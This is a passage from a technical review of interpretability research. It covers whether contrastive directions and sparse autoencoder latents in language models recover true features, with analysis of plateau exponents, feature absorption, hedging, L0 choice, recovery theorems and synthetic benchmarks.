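| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

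The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, thresholds, source texts and measures of response. In a test on 40 pairs, the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

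The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for steering vectors, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the one for principal components. The exponent for steering vectors may also partly reflect how the search selects them. Each vector is a local peak of the model's response, and the response must dip between two peaks, so mixtures of these vectors would tend to look weak even if the vectors were not features.

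The random controls are a weak test of the model, because a mixture of two random directions is another random direction, so p should be close to 2 whatever the model does. Much the same is true of random differences. These controls do show that the measurement has no strong bias towards high exponents. Principal components are a better test of the model, because a mixture of two components is usually not a component.

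### How much a single feature is favoured

The size of the advantage follows from the equation. If two directions break the plateau at the same distance, their even mixture needs a push that is longer by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is 1.062 at p = 2.42, or about 6 per cent more, and about 3 per cent more at p = 2.21. It would be 19 per cent more at p = 4, and no exponent could raise it above 41 per cent. On the earlier criterion, if a single feature scores 1, an even mixture of two scores 0.86 at p = 2.42, compared with 0.5 when the criterion uses fourth powers.

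Differences in importance can easily outweigh an advantage of this size. Suppose one feature breaks the plateau at a push of 1 and another at a push of 2. With p = 2.42, their even mixture breaks it at 1.32, before the second feature does. A ranking by how soon the model reacts would put the mixture above a real feature. A search for local peaks again avoids this problem, but here the peaks are shallow, so noise could hide them.

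### A toy model with known features

Gemma's true feature directions are unknown, so the study also tested a small network with known feature directions, based on a design by Dmitry Vaintrob. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4, 8 or 16 times as many features, two of which are active at a time. Its weights are random except for two scaling factors, which the researchers tuned to reduce error. The test therefore shows how an error-correcting design responds, but not whether training would produce one.

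For true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it rose with the number of features per neuron. In one network with 8,192 features, two single features broke the plateau at pushes of about 4.1 and 4.3, while an even mixture of the two broke it at 4.7. When the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent again fell towards 2. The exponent was between 2.3 and 2.6 when the overlap with the true features was about 0.8, similar to the values in language models.

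Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the exponent for a language model's true features is probably at least 2.3, roughly the median for contrastive directions. This is plausible if contrastive directions are only approximately right, but the measurements would look the same if the directions were accurate and the true exponent was low. Even with an exponent of 3.4, an even mixture of two features would need only 15 per cent more push than a single feature.

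In the toy model, an exponent fitted to pairs also does not predict the response to much larger mixtures. If the sum of overlaps with p = 3 described the whole network, a random direction, which combines thousands of features, would need a push almost four times as long as a single feature does. In the network with 8,192 features, the push needed to be only about 1.4 times as long. The 6 per cent figure for Gemma therefore cannot be scaled up to estimate a single feature's advantage over a mixture of many.

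### Why a high exponent does not identify a feature

Because the exponent separated candidate features from controls, a search for directions that maximise it could look for features without labelled examples. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in unpublished preliminary experiments and found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

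A necessary sign is one that every feature has. If the theory of error correction is right, an exponent of 2 counts against a candidate. Because a search will return anything that scores well, it also needs a sufficient sign, which only features have.

The exponent is not sufficient, as an example with four features at right angles shows. If the model responds to the sum of the fourth powers of the overlaps, the true exponent is 4.

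| Pair of directions | Score of each | Score of their even mixture | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₃ + d₄)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |

The second pair consists of two mixtures, but combining them halves the score exactly as it does for single features. This happens whenever the two mixtures share no features, because each contributes its own part of the sum. Their lower scores are then the only sign that the directions are mixtures, and scaling the axes removes it. The exponent therefore describes a pair of directions, and a search that maximises it could return two mixtures that share no features. This may partly explain why the preliminary search failed.

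The same problem affects the results for candidate features. A contrastive direction for Japanese could combine separate features for script, vocabulary and grammar and still have an exponent well above 2 when paired with a direction for honesty. The rotation tests do not rule this out, because they used mixtures of each candidate with a random direction, which overlaps slightly with nearly every feature. In the toy model, researchers could test mixtures of two or three known features directly.

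### Other explanations

The study offers two other explanations for plateaus. Training may have made the model robust to small disturbances in general, without a mechanism for correcting interference. Even then, the study argues, the difference between candidates and controls would show that the model treats the candidates specially. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the activation space, and later layers may move a disturbed activation back towards that surface. This would not require features with fixed directions.

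Further evidence suggests that real activations occupy special regions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, made artificial activations from sparse autoencoder latents and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. The artificial activations were therefore missing something that the model's robustness depends on, even though they were built from supposed features.

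Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied these regions in several larger models and found that real activations sit in separate basins, where later layers draw nearby activations closer together relative to their surroundings. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance behaved differently at first but became more like real ones as they passed through the layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied different basins, and moving the activation at an answer's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

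They also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, worked better than using one well-tuned strength for every token. On web text, it raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent.

Basins could produce an exponent above 2 without any correction of individual features. If two directions each lead into a different basin, reaching either basin may require moving further along a mixture of the two. But a basin can correspond to something much broader than a feature. Chinese text differs from English in script, vocabulary and grammar, so a direction that leads from one basin to the other could have a high exponent and still be a mixture.

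## Why sparse autoencoders can learn mixtures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find a set of directions that scores well as a whole, based on how accurately the directions reconstruct a network's activations and how few of them each reconstruction uses. Neither criterion requires each direction to represent a single feature. When features tend to occur together, a set that contains mixtures often scores better than the set of true features.

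### The architecture and the loss

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of latent values z₁, z₂, …, most of which are zero. The decoder turns the list back into an estimate of h:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, wᵢ is its decoder direction, cᵢ is a constant that sets how easily it fires, and b is an offset shared by all the latents. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the average of

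‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latent values, and λ sets its weight. Training also keeps each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the output.

Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each activation, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per activation across a batch. Researchers call the average number of active latents L0.

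A latent's encoder direction helps determine when it fires, and its decoder direction is what the latent adds to the estimate. The two can differ, so a latent can have a correct decoder direction and still fire on the wrong inputs.

### The cost of keeping two features apart

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the L1 penalty encourages latents for common combinations of features. Suppose two features at right angles fire together at strength 1. If each has its own latent, the penalty applies to two values of 1, a total of 2. A single latent in the direction of their sum, scaled to length one, can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the mixture has the lower loss.

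If the penalty is the sum of zᵢ^q, it equals 2 for separate latents and 2^(q/2) for the mixture, so the mixture's penalty is smaller by a factor of 2^(1−q/2).

| Penalty | Two separate latents | One latent for the sum | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (q = 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of values (q = 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Sum of square roots (q = 1/2) | 2 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| Number of active latents (q near 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

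The closer the penalty comes to counting active latents, the more it favours the mixture. This is consistent with the earlier rule that minimising a sum of absolute values favours single features, because that sum ran over a direction's overlaps with the true features, whereas this one runs over the latent values for one activation. An activation with two active features is itself a mixture, so the latent that represents it with the lowest penalty is also a mixture.

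The table assumes that the two features always fire in the same proportion. If their strengths are instead 1 and s, with s below 1, the mixture doesn't reduce the number of active latents, because the SAE needs two either way. It still reduces the L1 penalty, from 1 + s to 1 + 0.41s. A penalty on the number of active latents therefore favors mixtures more when proportions are fixed, but the L1 penalty favors them over a wider range of inputs.

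### How often features co-occur, and how many latents there are

An SAE that uses a latent for a mixture has one fewer latent for other features. Till considers an SAE with three latents and a network with three features, where features 1 and 2 are common and often fire together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE can learn all three features, or it can learn feature 1, feature 2, and their sum. The second solution lowers the sparsity penalty whenever features 1 and 2 fire together, but it fails to reconstruct feature 3.

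Suppose all strengths are 1 and feature 3 fires alone. With λ = 0.1, the second set, with the mixture, has the lower loss if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as feature 3. With λ = 0.5 the ratio is only 2.4, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 170. These figures account for the L1 penalty making the best latent values slightly too small. Lowering λ therefore helps the autoencoder keep rare features, but it also weakens the pressure towards sparse solutions that made the method attractive.

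With a fourth latent, the SAE can learn all three features and the sum of the pair, and the sum still lowers the loss whenever the pair occurs. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 possible pairs, so even a very wide SAE can fill its extra latents with common combinations before it learns the rarest features.

Till uses this to explain why wider SAEs split features. In an SAE with 512 latents, Anthropic had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. With 16,384 latents, it found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. These could be mixtures of a feature for "the" with features for topics, or they could be features that the model really has. The splitting alone does not show which. Till suggests checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematics.

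If a dictionary can be arbitrarily wide, the L1 penalty favours latents that match whole activations, whether or not those activations are single features. The length of a sum of vectors cannot exceed the sum of their lengths, so any set of latents that rebuilds an activation exactly has a penalty at least as large as the activation's length. A single latent that points in the activation's direction reaches this minimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that as dictionaries widen, they refine their categories until every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent. That analysis assumes that the best latent values are chosen for each activation. In a real SAE, as Till noted, neighbouring latents would probably fire together.

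### A toy experiment and the other-basis reply

An experiment in March 2024 tested Till's argument on a network with four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Every input contained one x and one y, much as an object has one shape and one colour, and all four pairs were equally common. The experimenters trained one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to compress these inputs into two dimensions. The network placed x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions on one axis, and y₁ and y₂ likewise on the other. The experimenters then trained SAEs on the resulting two-dimensional points, with five learning rates and five values of λ.

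When the two active features always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned directions for pairs such as x₂ + y₁. Of the five SAEs shown for one setting, only one found any true features. When the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. In a third version, where 75 per cent of inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found true features more often, but not reliably at any setting.

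A reader replied that these results were a success for the SAEs. The experimenters chose to describe the data with the features x and y, but the same plane has infinitely many other pairs of perpendicular axes. The SAE is trained only on the points in the plane, and someone who started from the diagonal directions could have generated the same points.

This reply is correct for the first version. If both strengths are always equal, every point lies on one of four diagonal rays, and a network with four features on those rays, firing one at a time, would give identical activations. No search that uses only activations can then identify the true features, as with the features that always fire together.

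The reply fails for the second version, in which the strengths vary independently and the points fill a square with edges parallel to the true feature directions. Rotating a square by 45 degrees changes how it looks, and independent component analysis could recover the edge directions, as it can with a parallelogram. The variance of a square is the same in every direction, so it has no unique principal components for the SAEs to find, contrary to another reader's suggestion.

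The L1 penalty better explains why SAEs can learn mixtures. With perfect reconstruction, the latents' total value averages 1 when they lie along the true directions and 0.94 when they lie along the diagonals, which mix the features. The mixtures therefore have a lower loss, even though the data contains information about the true features.

In the third version, the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. The true directions have the lower penalty whenever more than about 22 per cent of the inputs contain a single feature. The SAEs that still learned mixtures must have failed for another reason, most likely because training stopped at a poor local minimum. Till suspected that SAEs with so few parameters get stuck easily. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mixtures can have a lower loss than the true features, but not that they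 do whenever an SAE learns them.

### Feature absorption

Till's mixture needed a spare latent because features 1 and 2 also fired separately. If one feature never fires without the other, as "dog" never fires without "animal", the SAE needs no spare latent to learn a mixture. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed feature 1, the child, so that it fired only when feature 0, the parent, did.

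| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 is active without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 is active | Feature 0 and feature 1 together |
| 2 and 3 | Their own feature is active | Their own feature |

Latent 1 has absorbed the parent. On an input with both features, it fires alone, so the L1 cost is 1.41 instead of 2 and the reconstruction stays perfect. On an input with only the parent, the cost and reconstruction are the same as in the true solution, so absorption lowers the total cost. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* generalises the example with the condition that no latent in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active. A correct pair of latents for a parent and child breaks this condition, so better training cannot make the SAE keep such a pair.

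The same thing happens in language models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, includes a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has a different latent. The second latent's direction overlaps the "starts with S" direction by only 0.12, about a fifth as much as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues deleted the second latent, the model became worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, deleting it had no significant effect.

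Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, hundreds in all, from three families of models. Absorbed features are also hard to spot. The "short" latent has an overlap of 0.12, so it looks like a clean detector of one word, and the missing case in the main latent is easy to overlook. An auditor who relied on a latent for deception could miss a class of deceptive outputs that more specific latents had absorbed.

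*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create solutions of this kind where training can settle. In its example, one latent detects Border Collies and another detects the three remaining dog breeds.

A different merger can occur when several child features are active at once. *HiPACE* (2026) compares one latent for a family such as fruit with separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose each active latent adds λ to the loss, k children are active, and each child adds its own component of length α to what the family shares. The family latent then gives a loss of λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², while k separate latents give a loss of kλ and no error. The family latent gives the lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). This threshold falls towards α² as k grows, so the SAE is more likely to lose the distinctions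 between children when more of them are active.

### Feature hedging

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, but reconstruction error can also produce mixtures if the SAE has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with a single latent and two features at right angles. Ideally the latent would track only one feature. In the paper's main example, feature 1 fired on 25 per cent of inputs, and feature 2 fired on a fifth of those and never without feature 1. The latent learned feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2.

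We can derive that proportion by assuming that the latent reads and writes along the same direction w. The reconstruction error is then lowest where the average squared reading is highest, as in principal component analysis. The average squared reading is 0.2a₁² + 0.05(a₁ + a₂)², where a₁ and a₂ are the overlaps of w with the features. It peaks when a₂ is 0.24 times a₁, which puts w 13 degrees from feature 1. The error there is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that tracks feature 1 exactly. Mixing gets worse as the two features fire together more often. If feature 1 fires alone on 10 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 on 30 per cent, the best direction is 40 degrees from feature 1, almost an equal mixture.

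Hedging can also occur when features are correlated without a hierarchy. When feature 2 was more likely to fire with feature 1 than without it, the latent again included some of feature 2, although a strong L1 penalty prevented this. When feature 2 was less likely to fire with feature 1, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and the penalty did not prevent it. When the two features were independent, the latent represented only feature 1, and the SAE's constant offset supplied the average level of feature 2. In both correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features.

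Researchers measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 latents to each trained SAE and training it further. If the old latents contain parts of features that the new latents now track, the further training should remove those parts and change the old decoder directions along the new ones. The old directions changed in this way more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, the new latent tracked links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

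Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. An SAE for a language model probably both hedges and absorbs, because it has fewer latents than the model has features and many of those features are related.

### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still learn mixtures if too few of them can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy data set with five features at right angles to each other, each active 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to fire with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, meaning that two latents fired on average, recovered every feature. A second SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive amount of feature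 0. When feature 0 tended not to fire with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount instead.

The mechanism is the same as with missing latents. If the latent for feature 0 cannot fire, the latent for feature 1 can reduce the average error by including the amount of feature 0 that usually appears with feature 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

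The next experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at low L0 this would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

With an L0 of 18, which is too high, some latents again mixed features, though many stayed correct, whereas an L0 that was too low damaged every latent. Mixing at a high L0 can occur when the SAE rebuilds a single feature from two mixtures. For example, the sum and the difference of features 1 and 2 add up to twice feature 1, and a high L0 allows both latents to be active at once.

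The true features of Gemma-2-2b are unknown, so the researchers had to estimate the right L0 indirectly. A decoder direction that follows one feature should give a reading near zero on most inputs, while one that mixes many features will give a nonzero reading on nearly all of them. They ranked the readings of all the decoder directions over a batch of inputs and recorded the size of the reading about halfway down the list. In the toy data, this reading was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best in that range. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

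The two measures agree, so many public SAEs probably have too low an L0. The best L0 is less certain, because the score on layer 5 was nearly flat above an L0 of 200. On layer 12, some latents seemed to become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others became more mixed, so there may be no single best value. The toy features were all at right angles, so the test did not include interference.

### What the recovery theorems require

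Several theorems show that SAEs can recover true features under suitable conditions. The most direct is in Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their data model makes each activation a sum of a few feature directions with positive strengths. It allows many more features than dimensions, on three main conditions:

- The number of features active at once stays below a fixed limit, however many features there are.
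- Any two feature directions are nearly at right angles.
- Of the inputs on which a feature is active, any one other feature is also active on a share far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine the features up to order, scale and splitting. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reconstructs the data either contains nearly the same directions or splits some of them into parts that add up to the originals.

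A second theorem, by Chen and colleagues, concerns the training of a simplified SAE that gives every latent the same fixed negative constant, so each fires only rarely. They assume that the feature directions are random and that no feature is much rarer or weaker than the others. If the SAE is wide enough, after a small number of training steps every feature has at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it.

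The third condition rules out most of the cases that cause trouble. With a million features, 1/√n is 0.1 per cent, but "short" shares all of its occurrences with "starts with S". The limit also seems to be real, because in simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the proportion of shared occurrences approached 1/√n, about 6 per cent.

The theorem guarantees a matching latent for every feature, but it also allows latents that match no feature. If three features of equal strength are active at a time and each latent fires on 1 per cent of inputs, the theorem requires about a million latents per feature, and it does not establish what the rest of them represent. Simulations succeeded with only a few latents per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the proof's simplifying assumption that each latent is trained independently. In practice, once one latent has learned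 a feature, the others are less likely to learn it too.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, require the SAE to recover every feature's strength as well as its direction. They study SAEs without constant terms or a penalty, on data where features are active independently and do not interfere positively. They prove full recovery only as the probability that any given feature is inactive approaches 1, so that nearly every non-empty input contains exactly one feature. An L0 of 200 or more for Gemma-2-2b would be very far from this limit.

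One example from Cui and colleagues uses three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the three correct directions but returns strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation, but a better encoder could at least have returned those values. In this example the SAE fails to read the features correctly, rather than learning a mixture. Cui and colleagues also go too far in concluding that full disentanglement is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. Their theorem shows only that extreme sparsity is sufficient for full disentanglement with this type of SAE, and their examples do not cover all encoders.

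Even a perfect reconstruction can leave the latent values undetermined. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two different sets of active latents can account for the same data. Suppose an SAE has latents for blue squares, red circles, red squares and blue circles, and each latent's direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A blue square and a red circle together then give the same activation as a red square and a blue circle, so no encoder can recover which pair is present. Shi and colleagues therefore advise checking whether the conditions of a recovery guarantee hold for each kind of data and each method.

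### Remedies and their measured effects

Till proposed adding a penalty for decoder directions that overlap. In a reader's quick test on a one-layer language model, a penalty of this kind lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at almost the same L0. The test did not show that the new directions were closer to the true features. Two versions of the penalty failed to help in the four-feature experiment. This is unsurprising because the diagonal mixtures are at right angles or opposite to one another, just like the true features. The penalty would discourage the absorbed latents in the parent and child example, but also true features that overlap.

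Another approach, from Cui and colleagues, gives more weight to reconstruction errors on dimensions that seem to respond to fewer features. They tested it on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using a score for how well automatic explanations predict when latents fire. The score rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 across the twelve layers. A mixture with an easily described pattern could also score well, so the gain is only indirect evidence of better recovery of true features.

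Chen and colleagues based a practical method, Group Bias Adaptation, on their training theorem. It divides the latents into groups and adjusts their bias terms so that each group fires at its own target rate. Grouping helps the method find rare features. In synthetic data, a version with one group recovered far fewer of the weaker features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others, while the grouped version still found many that were less than a tenth as common. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the method matched the best available balance of sparsity and reconstruction. That result is little evidence about mixtures, because an incorrect SAE can beat the correct one on the same comparison.

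Correcting L0 is simpler, but the result depends on whether training starts with L0 too high or too low. In the toy data with 11 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered the features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Their program for adjusting L0 automatically worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

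Some remedies build relationships between latents into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in a hierarchy, because otherwise a latent for a combination of features can reconstruct the input as well as separate latents do, with fewer latents active. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) attributes splitting and absorption to SAEs assigning the same feature to different latents on different inputs, and adds a penalty for this inconsistency.

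A matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few latents can reconstruct each activation on their own, as can a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. The early latents therefore have to cover general features without gaps, which reduces absorption. But each early group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges more. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the encoder direction of the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by changing how much each group's reconstruction error counts. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner group a quarter of the usual weight made hedging and absorption nearly cancel and produced an almost perfect SAE.

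SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b with five nested groups, each given 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, did better than both ordinary and standard matryoshka SAEs on three tests. These measured feature splitting, classification from a few latents, and how well deleting latents changes one concept without affecting others. On a related test of removing an unwanted concept, higher weights worked better, though it is not fully clear why. A single weight also cannot always cancel the errors for every parent and child at once. One proposed solution is to learn a separate weight for each latent.

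## How well sparse autoencoders recover features and how far their results repeat

The training loss explains why an SAE can learn mixtures. To find out how often this happens, researchers train SAEs on artificial activations with known feature directions and count how many of those directions each SAE finds.

### Recovery from artificial activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own firing threshold. They scored each true feature by its overlap with the closest decoder direction.

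When all features fired equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other three SAEs recovered almost none. The BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 features with an overlap above 0.8, yet it explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations.

In a second data set, firing rates ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, which is closer to the long-tailed rates in language models. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so this measure did not reflect the difference in how many features they recovered.

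Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 latents on every activation, which leaves fewer alternative solutions than fixing only the average, as BatchTopK does. They did not test this explanation. The number of active features in the data typically varies between about 15 and 25, so TopK's limit does not match the data better than BatchTopK's.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

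A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding any features. Suppose its 3,200 decoder directions are random. The 20 directions closest to any given activation have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28 with it, so their sum extends 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the activation. Their perpendicular parts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(20 × 0.92) = 4.3. When scaled to fit best, the sum explains 5.6²/(5.6² + 4.3²), or 63 per cent, of the variance. The three SAEs that failed on equally common features explained only slightly more.

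When some features fire more often than others, an SAE can also gain a lot by recovering a few common ones. In the second data set, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity. An SAE that recovers only these and approximates the rest with unrelated directions can plausibly reach 71 per cent.

### Other artificial benchmarks

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made a larger data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form trees in which a child fires only if its parent does, and others are correlated. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, one for every four features.

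The main score is the F1 of each latent as a detector for its closest feature. F1 is high only if the latent fires on most inputs that contain the feature and on few that do not. The best SAEs, which were matryoshka SAEs, averaged about 0.88. Classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

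The next table compares these results with a simulation by Chen and colleagues, who used their Group Bias Adaptation method. The interference column gives the estimated typical error that other active features add to a reading that should be 1, assuming the features have random directions and equal strengths.

| Artificial data | Features and dimensions | Active at once | Interference | Recovery |
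|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firing rates | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK 99.9%, three others almost none |
| Varied firing rates | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK 43%, three others 7–9% |
| Three features per input | 4,096 in 128 | 3 | 0.13 | Group Bias Adaptation nearly all |
| Trees and correlations | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 0.21 | F1 of 0.88 for the best SAEs |

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because the features in their data were independent. But their 100-dimensional data also has unusually strong interference. If Gemma-2-2b has 200 to 250 active features in its 2,304 dimensions, as the search for the best L0 suggested, its interference would be about 0.3, between the two benchmarks. The 7 to 9 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well while recovering few features, but it is a poor estimate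 of what share of features SAEs recover from language models.

Recovery also depends on the details of training. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench with their own settings, they got nearly the opposite ranking. With 20 active latents, the average overlap between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted their training to the benchmark, with an extra loss term that kept more matryoshka latents in use, and they measured recovery differently. Neither result shows which architecture is best at recovering features.

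In SynthSAEBench, a matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best of all the types tested but recovered features poorly. This type of SAE chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse. This fits the calculation above, because having fewer dimensions makes it easier to build any activation out of the wrong directions.

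### Random baselines on language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge its SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs with partly random components could pass these tests too. They trained three such baselines on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
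- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that recognise a concept from one or five latents. The editing column measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

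| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. Across layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the results show that a respectable score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered true features, because among more than 70,000 latents, some will track a given concept by chance.

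The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that overlaps its starting point by 0.8 can still overlap a feature at right angles to that starting point by 0.6, which is slightly more than an even mixture of three features overlaps each of them. Training can therefore give every latent a substantial part of a real feature, and the encoder can learn when that feature is present. The baseline shows that very noisy directions can pass the editing test, but not that random ones would.

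A fully frozen decoder tests more cleanly how much of the reconstruction is due to chance. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, it explained 43 per cent of the variance in Gemma and 27 per cent in Llama. The earlier calculation, which uses only the numbers of dimensions, latents and active latents, predicts 41 and 30 per cent. A dictionary that contains no information about the model can therefore explain roughly half as much of the variance in Gemma as a trained SAE does.

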